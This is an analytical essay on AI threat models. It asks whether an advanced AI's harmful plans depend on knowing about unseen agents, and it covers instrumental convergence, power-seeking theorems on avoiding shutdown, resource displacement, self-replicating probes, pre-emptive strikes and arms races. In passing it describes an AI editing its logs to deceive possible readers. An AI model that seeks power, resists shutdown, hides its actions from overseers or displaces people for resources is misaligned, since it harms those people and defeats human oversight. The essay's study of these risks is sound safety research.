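# Whether an Advanced AI's Strategy Depends on Knowing About Agents It Cannot Observe

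## What it means for a plan to depend on an agent that cannot be seen

A threat model for advanced artificial intelligence describes how a capable AI system could come to cause serious harm. It covers the system's goals, its abilities and its beliefs about its surroundings, including other agents such as people, governments, rival AI systems and perhaps civilisations around other stars. Threat models make different assumptions about agents that the AI has no direct evidence of. In some, the danger comes from the AI's reasoning about agents it has never detected, while in others the AI would cause the same harm even if it had never considered that another agent might exist.

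Plans differ in whether they depend on knowing about unseen agents because they can cause harm in different ways. An AI that turns all the matter within reach into machinery destroys whoever lives there, whether or not it knows about them. An AI that strikes first because a rival may be hiding somewhere must at least suspect that rivals exist, and one that gives in to a threat from a distant mind has to work out what that mind would threaten. The difference matters in practice because one safety proposal is to build an AI that does not think about certain other minds at all, which can only block plans that would have used knowledge of those minds.

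### Kinds of unobserved agent

An unobserved agent is one that the AI receives no direct evidence about. The reason the evidence is missing determines what the AI could learn with more effort.

- Distant agents are too far away for any signal to have arrived, like a civilisation in a remote galaxy. Better telescopes help only as far as light has had time to travel.
- Hidden agents are within reach but conceal themselves, as a rival laboratory's secret system would. A search might uncover them, and might also alert them.
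- Isolated agents run where no channel connects them to the AI. A second copy of the same model on a separate server is the standard case, and the AI may know exactly what such a copy is like while hearing nothing from it.
- Agents not yet built leave no trace, so the AI can only forecast them.
- Hypothetical agents are those whose existence is itself a conjecture, such as the operators of a simulation in which the AI might be running.

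The kinds overlap (an alien civilisation may be both distant and hypothetical).

A plan can affect a party, the planner's model can include that party, and the planner can observe it. People often confuse these three relations. Suppose an engineer dams a river. The dam affects every creature in the valley, but the engineer's plan includes only the villages, and the engineer may have visited just one of them. A plan can affect a party that the planner has neither modeled nor observed. A planner can also include a party without observing it, as a careful engineer does by allowing for villages missing from the map. A target, meaning a party at which the planner deliberately aims, must appear in the plan at least under some description, such as "whoever lives downstream". The fact that an AI harmed someone doesn't, by itself, show whether it knew of them.

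### Four grades of dependence

Plans that involve unobserved agents depend on them to very different degrees. At the lowest level, no dependence, the AI would do the same thing whether or not the agent existed. At the next level, class-level belief, the AI believes that agents of some kind probably exist but doesn't know of any particular one. For example, a burglar who avoids houses with lights on believes that someone is probably home, without knowing of any particular occupant.

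A plan can also rely on correlated decisions, which are choices by separate agents that tend to match because the agents reason alike, although neither influences the other. The AI needs to believe that the other agent thinks much as it does, but it can get that belief from examining itself. The most demanding kind of dependence is on a detailed model of a particular agent's mind, good enough to predict what that agent wants and how it would respond to specific acts.

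Dependence has a simple formal test. Let *p* be the probability that the agent exists. If an act *a* pays *U*(*a*, 1) when the agent exists and *U*(*a*, 0) when it does not, the expected payoff of *a* is

*p* × *U*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*a*, 0).

The plan depends on the agent if the act with the highest expected payoff changes as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Each act's expected payoff is linear in *p*, so an act that is best at both ends is best everywhere in between. Ties aside, the plan therefore depends on the agent exactly when the AI would choose differently if it were sure the agent existed than if it were sure the agent didn't.

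Suppose an AI is deciding whether to expand into new territory, where it may or may not have a neighbour that would retaliate.

| | No neighbour | Neighbour exists and retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 10 | −20 |
| Hold back | 4 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that there is a neighbour, the expected payoff from expanding is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. The payoff from holding back is 4 whether or not there is one, so expanding is best only when *p* is below 0.2. An AI that puts the chance of a neighbour at 15% therefore expands, and one that puts it at 25% holds back, even though neither has observed a neighbour.

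The AI's decision also depends on how likely a neighbour is to retaliate. If a neighbour would retaliate only with probability *r*, and would otherwise leave the AI with its 10, the expected payoff of expanding becomes 10 − 30*pr*. An AI that is certain it has a neighbour but thinks retaliation only 10% likely would still expand, with an expected payoff of 7. To estimate *r*, the AI needs some idea of what neighbours are like. A rough view of neighbours in general may be enough, but a model of this particular neighbour is more useful when the options have similar expected payoffs.

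In the same example, the AI has a reason to find out whether the territory is empty before it acts. At *p* = 0.1 it expands and expects 7. If it could learn the truth first, it would expand when the territory is empty and hold back otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Perfect information would therefore add 2.4. The gain rises to 4.8 at *p* = 0.2, where expanding and holding back have the same expected payoff. It falls to zero when the AI is certain either way, so an AI that is sure it is alone has no reason to check.

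### A copy in another room

Correlated decisions complicate the test, because whether the best act changes with *p* can depend on the rule by which the agent judges acts. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what it causes. Under evidential decision theory, it judges an act by what it should expect to be true, given that it performs the act. The two rules usually agree, but they disagree in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) uses payoffs under which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

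Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, in a separate room and facing the same choice. A causal reasoner defects because its choice cannot affect the copy's, and cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. An evidential reasoner cooperates because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice it does, so it should expect a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting.

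Suppose now that the copy exists with probability *p*, that two agents deciding independently give the same answer with probability *q* (the agreement rate), and that cooperating still costs 1 when the other room is empty. For the evidential reasoner, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is 3*p*(2*q* − 1) − 1. With an exact copy (*q* = 1), it cooperates once *p* passes one third. With an agreement rate of 0.8, it needs *p* above about 0.56, and with a rate of two thirds or lower, no value of *p* is enough. For the causal reasoner, the advantage is −1 at every value of *p*. Two agents with identical beliefs about an unseen copy can therefore differ on whether it matters to their plans. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, and we don't know which, if either, an advanced AI would follow. Proposals for cooperation with distant agents depend heavily on the answer.

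### Uncertainty and unawareness

So far the AI has considered that a neighbour might exist and has lacked only facts about it. Game theory has a standard treatment of that situation, from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, the first must estimate the second's payoffs, then the second's estimate of the first's payoffs, then the second's estimate of the first's estimate, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by combining everything private to a player (payoffs, resources, beliefs) into a "type". The game is then analysed as if a lottery had first assigned the types and each player had seen only its own. All players know the lottery's odds, so a single probability distribution replaces the endless series of estimates.

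The neighbour can be fitted into this scheme with a small adjustment. Harsanyi lists three basic things that players may not know: the physical results of their strategies, the players' utilities, and the strategies open to each player. He holds that every other case reduces to these. The existence of a player is not on the list, but it can be included by adapting his treatment of unavailable strategies. He treats an unavailable strategy as one that is available but has a payoff so low that its owner would never use it. Similarly, the model can represent an absent neighbour as a type of neighbour that never does anything, and *p* becomes the chance that the lottery drew the active type. This works only if someone has already put the neighbour on the list of players.

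Leaving a possibility off the list altogether is unawareness, which is different from giving it a low probability. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the formal work on the subject, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In the probabilistic models Schipper surveys, an agent must be aware of an event even to give it probability zero. Awareness is also symmetric, so an agent that can consider that there is a neighbour can also consider that there is none. An AI that is unaware of a neighbour therefore does not believe that it is alone, because it has never considered the question.

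In a single choice, an unaware agent still acts as if *p* were 0. If the true probability of a retaliating neighbour is 0.5, an AI that knows this holds back and collects 4. An unaware AI expands, expecting to gain 10, though its true expected payoff is a loss of 5. At a true probability of 0.1, unawareness makes no difference, because the informed AI would also expand. Here the AI's awareness protects the neighbour, since only the thought of retaliation stops the AI from expanding. The effect would reverse if attacking were worthwhile only when a rival existed, because an unaware AI would then see no reason to attack.

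The equation of unawareness with *p* = 0 breaks down once events can surprise the agent. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, give an example with a decision maker who must pick policy 0 or policy 1, each suited to one of two states of the world. An expert who sees the state recommends "0" or "1". A wrong policy costs each of them 1, and a false recommendation costs the expert a further 10, so the expert has every reason to be honest. Suppose the decision maker has only ever conceived of the state that suits policy 0. If the recommendation "1" arrives, she can only conclude that the expert has behaved irrationally, and she sticks with policy 0. Suppose instead that she has conceived of the other state and given it probability zero. The recommendation now has a sensible explanation, and she switches to policy 1. (Ordinary Bayesian updating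 could never lift a probability off zero. In the authors' solution concept, players who meet a surprise adopt whichever belief best makes sense of the other side's behaviour.)

An unaware agent that looks for an explanation may also find the wrong one. In a variant of the example, the decision maker rejects good advice because she comes to believe that the expert's interests are opposed to hers. Similarly, an AI that had never considered neighbours and then picked up a strange signal might dismiss it or imagine a sender quite unlike the real one. This seems a difficulty for any scheme that relies on keeping an AI ignorant, because the AI has to stay ignorant whatever it later encounters.

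Feinberg's theory allows a player to be unaware that another player exists. In his example, a baker named Alice owes Bob's coffee shop a delivery on Monday. Bob notices roadworks that give her only an even chance of getting through, and he is confident that she is unaware of them. If he warns her, a clause on unforeseen events lets her deliver on Tuesday at the full price, which gives him a payoff of −2. If he says nothing, she will attempt the Monday delivery and his expected payoff is 0, so he says nothing. But Alice has an employee, Carol, who lives beside the roadworks and gains by reporting them, and Bob has never thought of her. Carol texts Alice, the goods come on Tuesday, and Bob gets −2. Knowing about Carol would not have helped him, because warning Alice also yields −2 and silence can do no worse. His plan therefore does not depend on Carol by the formal test, although his payoff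 does.

Two more of Feinberg's examples bear on whether ignorance makes conduct safer. In the first, two players play the prisoner's dilemma above ten times. Each knows that defection is possible but believes that the other has not thought of it and would do so after seeing a single defection. Each therefore plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, hoping for 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Both are surprised when the other also defects in the last round, and they finish with 18 each. Had both been openly aware of the option from the start, the usual reasoning for a game of known length would have led them to defect throughout, for a total of 0. In the second example, Alice has an action she thinks is secret, but Bob knows about it and knows that she thinks so. She plays it expecting 4 and gets 0, while Bob gets 1. The game's only equilibrium would have given them 2 each. Both examples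 involve mistakes about what the other player is aware of, rather than about whether a player exists, but they still count against any general rule that less awareness means less harm.

An agent can also suspect that its picture is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Schipper repeats an example from Halpern and Rêgo in which a family doctor who has never heard of a certain disease refers a patient to a specialist, because she expects specialists to know of diseases that she does not. An AI could similarly leave a margin of safety for parties it has not imagined. It would then act with some of the caution that a high *p* would produce, without any belief about neighbours in particular.

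### What a superintelligence would still not know

Greater intelligence does not guarantee that an AI system will know which other agents exist. Intelligence helps an agent draw conclusions from evidence, but it does not supply the evidence. No agent can detect a signal from a distant galaxy before the signal arrives, or observe what is running on a sealed server.

Prediction has limits too, even where evidence is plentiful. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, and quantum mechanics guarantees that there is always some uncertainty. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. More precise measurement extends the forecast only logarithmically, so if a thousandfold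 gain in precision adds a few days, another thousandfold gain adds only about the same number again. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson describe the question of whether the whole human brain is chaotic as partly unsolved. If it is chaotic, some human behaviour would be impossible to predict, and even an AI that could observe a person for as long as it liked might be unable to model that person's mind in detail.

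Beliefs about a class of agents are easier to justify than beliefs about a particular agent. Heninger and Johnson point out that one can reliably predict the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems even when their motion is unpredictable, much as a climatologist can give the average rainfall for a month whose weather nobody can forecast. Similarly, an AI might arrive at a reasonable *p* for neighbours in general with no prospect of learning what any one of them will do. This is not guaranteed, because in more complicated chaotic systems the statistics can also shift unpredictably.

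## Resource use that harms parties the system has never identified

An AI needs at least a rough idea of what its neighbours are like to predict them, but not to take their fuel or computers. Suppose a system needs electricity for a long calculation and draws all it can from the public grid. Hospitals on that grid lose power whether or not the system knows what a hospital is. It would have done the same if there had been no hospitals, so its plan doesn't depend on them.

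### The instrumental convergence argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, uses the example of a robot built only to play chess. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot would try to get more of them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

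Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For resources, the argument has five steps:

1. The AI has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to further that goal.
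2. More matter, energy or computing power would help.
3. The AI can get more at a cost below the benefit.
4. Nothing else that the AI values outweighs the benefit.
5. The AI therefore takes the resources.

No step mentions a victim. The harm occurs because somebody was already using what the AI took. People's welfare would matter at step 4 if the AI valued it, but that step holds equally for an AI that knows about them and doesn't care and for one that has never heard of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this point in an often-quoted remark that the AI need neither love nor hate you, since you are made of atoms it could use for something else.

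Bostrom gives two reasons why such an AI might harm people, and they require different knowledge. A machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself. He adds in a note that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. To remove a threat, the machine must at least suspect that someone could threaten it, but it can use up a resource without knowing that the resource is a person.

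Modest goals offer less protection than they seem to. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and it would keep rechecking as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. An AI that cares only about its home planet could still harvest distant matter to build defences for it.

An indifferent AI also has little reason to find out who lives where. As in the earlier example of the neighbour, checking is useful only if the answer could change what the AI does, and this AI would take the land either way.

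### A model with regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically. It divides the universe into regions in which the AI acts separately, and the AI's total utility is the sum of its scores for each region. The AI is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose that extracting resources from such a region yields at least as many as it uses, and that the AI could score higher elsewhere with those resources than without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The same holds if the AI cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the largest possible difference in the region's score.

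Their toy example shows the mechanism. Each region is a string of bits. The AI can burn any bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible outside region *h* and is indifferent to what happens in *h*. Suppose *h* holds four bits of any kind and the rest of the universe holds four 0s. If the AI leaves *h* alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns *h*, it can flip all four 0s without ever reading the bits in *h*, whatever they encoded.

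Suppose the AI does care about *h* and wants 1s there too. It then sets what it can to 1 and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. Inhabitants who preferred some other pattern are hardly better off than before, because the AI cares about the place but not about the wishes of whoever lives in it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the much greater supply of energy in space would lead a powerful AI to leave the Earth alone only if stripping the Earth as well took more resources than it yielded. They cite figures of roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day and another 10⁸ joules stored in the average square metre's plant and animal matter, so an indifferent AI collecting energy would have reason to use the biosphere. Some people object that trade is also useful for almost any goal, but in the model this holds only while trade brings the AI more than force would. That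 condition fits dealings between rough equals but offers little reassurance to a far weaker party.

The model covers places that contain other agents only if the AI can predict the results of its actions there. An AI could do that by treating resistance as a physical obstacle, like bad weather, but it would have to predict that resistance accurately. If the inhabitants fight back in ways the AI did not foresee, its ignorance harms both them and the AI.

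### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result that doesn't start from any particular goal. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, a reward function *R* assigns a value to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

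POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

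The theorems then compare how many goals favour each action, where the goals are all the versions of a reward function made by shuffling its rewards among the states. Under certain conditions on the layout of the environment, if one action opens up a copy of all the options that another does, plus others, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as the second. Avoiding shutdown is the main example. If an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can settle in any of three states, one of them shutdown, and the three rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six shufflings. With a hundred such states, it has the highest reward in 1% of them.

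The proof applies to optimal policies in finite environments with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The theorem doesn't describe an ignorant agent, because its agent always sees which state it is in and chooses as well as it could with full knowledge of how the environment works.

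The theorem also doesn't represent other agents separately. Any people in the environment are part of the rules by which one state leads to another. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers others.

### Objections

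Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people often conflate three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Fears of catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, but much of the argument supports only the weakest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

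He thinks the power-seeking theorem doesn't close this gap, because avoiding shutdown is not the same as conquering anyone, and power in Turner and colleagues' sense is equally useful to an agent that wants to save whales. He also suggests that designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for instance) that the agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's counting, most reward functions would then favour entering it. If that works, the danger is easy to fix. If it fails because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

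Thorstad's last objection to the theorem concerns the shuffling. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with the numbers reversed, and adding more possible crimes to the list doesn't make that person more likely to be a criminal. Training likewise makes some goals far more probable than others. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, since designers do try to specify good rewards, but reply that a reward function that avoids the bad kind of power-seeking may be hard to find. Thorstad's own evidence on training is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise the moral problem, but much weaker evidence about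 what a more capable system would do when acting on its own with a great deal to gain.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by imagining an agent with randomly chosen basic desires. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the desires it already has, and keeping its options open. But, as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. This gives some reason to expect that an AI that knows what people could offer it would not disempower them. It gives no reason to expect the same restraint from an AI that has never identified the people in its way, because that AI cannot count them among its options.

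In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position. He thinks the convergence claim contains some truth but may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He expects the claim to predict more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Those agents could also most easily take what they wanted without trading for it.

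The critics have a good case that usefulness alone does not lead to catastrophe, and that indifference needs its own argument. But none of these objections requires the AI to identify its victims. In Thorstad's bank example, a general concern for depositors and the law stops him, and he doesn't need to know who any of the depositors are. A system could be similarly considerate towards people it had never identified if it had some concern for people of that kind.

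### Expansion by self-copying probes

The most extreme case is expansion into space. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals would probably develop von Neumann probes, spacecraft that land, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. The AI would need to supply the resources for only one successful probe, because later probes would be built from material found along the way. The result would be a roughly spherical region of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. Discounting the future exponentially wouldn't stop the process, because the AI would discount the resources needed to build a later probe as well as the value of what that probe would gather.

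Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assess the feasibility of such a project in *Eternity in six hours*. They imagine taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the Sun's output. About six hours of that output would be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. They estimate that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.1 billion at 99%.

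In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model civilisations that expand in this way, which they call "grabby". Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. They explain this by supposing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the available space, so a species like ours could only have appeared before then. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates depend heavily on the model, since humanity is the only civilisation anyone has observed.

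The three accounts treat inhabitants differently. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the region to be colonised contains no intelligent life, and he warns that uncertainty about other powerful agents could change an AI's reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation covers energy, travel and collisions, and its result is the same whether or not anyone lives at the destination. In the grabby model, an expanding civilisation prevents species like ours from arising in the space it holds. The predicted spacing is the same whether it does so deliberately or simply by using up the planets.

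An AI launching a probe to a distant galaxy can almost never know who will live there when the probe arrives. Suppose the galaxy is 100 million light years away and the probe travels at 80% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, the light the AI sees at launch left the galaxy 100 million years ago, and the probe will take another 125 million years to get there. A civilisation could arise at any time in those 225 million years without the AI knowing about it at launch. On Earth, about that much time passed between the early dinosaurs and the first radio telescopes.

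### Which harms require knowledge of the victim

Displacement is unusual because it requires no knowledge of the victim. The table compares it with five other ways an AI could harm someone it can't observe and lists the minimum knowledge each requires. An AI that knew more could usually do the harm more effectively.

| Kind of harm | What the AI must know or believe | Lowest grade of dependence |
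|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Where the resources are and how to extract them | None |
| Indiscriminate release | How to make and release something that spreads | None as a by-product; class-level belief as a weapon |
| Pre-emption | That a rival may exist, and what action would disable it | Class-level belief |
| Deception | What an observer would see and conclude | Class-level belief |
| Extortion | What the victim values and how it responds to threats | Class-level belief with a channel to the victim; a detailed model without one |
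| Bargaining | What the other side wants, can deliver and would accept | Class-level belief with a channel; correlated decisions or a detailed model without one |

Displacement includes the hospitals left without power and the burnt bits in region *h*. The AI has to understand the resource, but it can ignore everything else in the area.

Indiscriminate release means releasing something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen, a pollutant or a computer worm. A worm infects any machine that has a particular flaw, so its maker must understand the flaw but need not know anything about the machines' owners. If the release is an accident or a by-product, the plan does not depend on anyone's existence. An AI that releases the worm as a weapon must believe that there is someone to hurt, but it need not know more about them than that they run the software.

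Pre-emption requires the AI to suspect that it has a rival, but the rival doesn't have to be real.

Deception requires some idea of an audience. An AI that edits its logs in case anyone is reading them doesn't need to know who the reader is, much as camouflage works on predators in general. Lying to a particular person takes far more knowledge, because the liar has to predict what that person believes and what they will check.

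Extortion requires more knowledge of the victim than resource use does, because a threat works only on someone who learns of it and has something to lose. Criminals who lock strangers' files need only a general belief that people value their files, but they also have to leave a note demanding payment. Omohundro similarly argues that an agent can commit itself to revenge that leaves it worse off, but that this deters others only once the agent has told them about it. If the threatener can't send a message, it has to predict that the victim will work out the threat unaided, which takes a detailed model of the victim's mind.

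Bargaining can do harm when a strong party imposes ruinous terms or when two parties agree to do something terrible to a third, but it isn't harmful in itself. A shop bargains with strangers by posting prices, which it can set with only a general idea of its customers. Two agents that can never exchange a message can't post prices to each other, so each must either model what the other wants or rely on the two of them reasoning alike.

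Keeping an AI ignorant of other minds would therefore do most against extortion and bargaining and least against displacement.

### An AI that looks before it expands

So far the AI has given no weight, or too little, to whoever might be living on the resources it wants. Suppose instead that destroying inhabitants would count as a loss of *w* by its own values. Taking a region's resources is worth 10, and the region is inhabited with probability *p*. The AI can take the resources at once, for an expected value of 10 − *pw*. Or it can first carry out a survey that costs *c*, then take the region only if it is empty, for 10(1 − *p*) − *c*. The survey is the better choice when

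*p*(*w* − 10) > *c*.

With *p* at 5%, four AI systems would compare the options as follows.

| AI | *w* | *c* | Take at once | Survey, and spare inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Mildly concerned | 5 | 0.1 | 9.75 | 9.4 |
| Strongly concerned | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 9.4 |
| Strongly concerned, in a hurry | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Only the strongly concerned AI with time to spare checks whether anyone lives in the region before taking it. The mildly concerned AI would take the region even if it were certain that people lived there, because its payoff would be 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 0 for staying away. This is the slightly caring AI in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem. The AI in a hurry accepts a 5% chance of destroying a civilisation because it would lose too much by stopping to look.

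An AI with no concern for others might still look for inhabitants before using resources if it feared resistance. In that case, *w* would stand for what the AI would lose in a fight, and looking would help only inhabitants strong enough to fight back.

Interstellar probes lose most of their reason to hurry once they arrive. Waiting before launch lets more galaxies drift out of reach, and a survey from home shows only how things stood when the light set out. But a probe that has travelled for 125 million years could spend a thousand more observing its destination before it touched anything, which would lengthen the trip by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Its makers would need to build that rule in early, because a message calling the probe back travels only a little faster than the probe. At 80% of the speed of light, they would have 25 million years after launch to send that message.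 At 99%, over the same distance, they would have only about one million.

If an AI has considered that a region might be inhabited, then, ignorance leads it to displace the inhabitants only when it also has too little concern for them or acts too hastily. But an AI that has never conceived of inhabitants acts as if *p* were 0, so it expects no benefit from a survey, however large *w* is. It could be patient and full of goodwill and still destroy a civilisation. The same can happen when an AI has too narrow an idea of what an inhabitant might be. A careful probe whose makers had only imagined life on the surfaces of planets could survey an icy moon, miss the life in the ocean underneath, and start digging.

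## Hidden rivals: striking first, and racing without seeing the other side

An AI that has detected no rival may still believe that one exists or that people will soon build one. This belief could lead it to strike first, or to neglect safety in order to stay ahead. Researchers have modelled both reactions and reached opposite conclusions about whether ignorance of rivals makes disaster less likely.

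### The Hobbesian trap

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that people attack one another for gain, for safety or for reputation. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace this list to the ancient historian Thucydides. In a Hobbesian trap, two sides would both prefer peace, but each attacks for safety because it fears that the other is about to attack.

Suppose an AI and a rival can each wait or strike, with these payoffs to the AI:

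| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −20 |
| Strike | 5 | −5 |

Let *q* now stand for the probability that a rival strikes. Waiting has an expected payoff of 10 − 30*q* and striking has one of 5 − 10*q*, so waiting is better only when *q* is below 0.25. Even an AI that strikes because *q* is above 0.25 would have preferred mutual restraint, which has a payoff of 10, to a surprise attack, which has a payoff of 5.

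The probability *q* is the probability *p* that a hidden rival exists times the probability *h* that an existing rival would strike. Having no rival is assumed to give the AI the same payoff as having a peaceful one. If *h* is 0.5, an AI that puts *p* at 0.4 waits, and one that puts it at 0.6 strikes. Neither knows anything about a particular rival, so a belief about rivals as a class is enough to change the AI's strategy. If *h* is below 0.25, the AI waits even when it is certain that it has a rival.

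More knowledge can make an attack either more or less likely. If the true value of *q* is 0.3, three AI systems would behave as follows.

| What the AI knows | What it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It has never thought of rivals | Waits | 1 |
| It knows that *q* is 0.3 | Strikes | 2 |
| It knows whether a rival is about to strike | Strikes only if one is | 5.5 |

The AI that knows only the odds strikes even in the 70% of cases in which nobody was going to attack it. It would not make those attacks if it had better information or if it had never thought of rivals. However, an AI that is unaware of rivals loses 20 whenever one does strike.

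### How fear of fear spreads

To estimate *h*, the AI has to consider what a rival would believe about the AI. A peaceful rival might strike because it expects the AI to strike, and the AI might strike because it expects this. Suppose that agents differ only in how much they gain by striking a rival that waits, and that everyone knows how common each kind of agent is.

| Kind of agent | Share of agents | Payoff for striking a rival that waits | Waits only while *q* is below |
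|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 12 | Never waits |
| Nervous | 10% | 9 | 0.0625 |
| Wary | 10% | 7 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 5 | 0.25 |

If each side knows the other exists, each faces at least a 10% chance of meeting an aggressive agent. That risk is enough to make the nervous agents strike too, which raises *q* to 0.2. The wary agents then strike, which raises *q* to 0.3, and at that level the ordinary agents strike as well. Everyone ends up with −5, even though 90% of them would have preferred mutual peace. If the nervous agents had been ordinary ones, the chain would have stopped at the start, because a 10% risk isn't enough to make wary agents strike.

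Doubt about whether a rival exists can also stop the chain. If each side thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other exists, the aggressive agents add just 0.05 to *q*, which gives no one else a reason to strike. The chain reaches every agent only if *p* is above about 0.83. Doubt helps less if each side already assumes that any rival would strike, because it should then strike whenever *p* is above 0.25.

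*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) proves that even a small chance of facing a player who would arm regardless can lead everybody to arm. In its game, two players decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. A player who is unarmed against an armed opponent loses *d*, and a player who is the only one armed gains *μ*. Each player also has a private cost *c* of arming, which is always less than *d*. A player whose cost is below *μ* arms whatever the other does. *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is at most *c*. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost, then for any *μ* above zero, the only equilibrium is one in which everybody arms.

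For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with *d* = 10 and *μ* = 0.08. Only 1% of players would arm unconditionally. But a 1% risk of facing an armed opponent makes arming worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.18, or 2.2% of players. A 2.2% risk makes it worthwhile for 3.8%, and so on until everyone arms at the fifteenth step.

Baliga and Sjöström also show how to stop the spiral. It can't start if both sides know one player's preferences for certain. Even unenforceable talk can help if unconditionally aggressive players are rare enough. In their solution, players with intermediate costs announce that they are hawks, while everyone else, including the most aggressive players, claims to be a dove. Two players who both say they are hawks can then trust each other not to arm, and two who both say they are doves no longer have to worry about the intermediate players,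 who would have spread the fear. In the four-group example, if the nervous and wary agents could be identified, an ordinary agent facing someone from neither group would have only a 12.5% chance of facing an aggressive agent, so it would wait.

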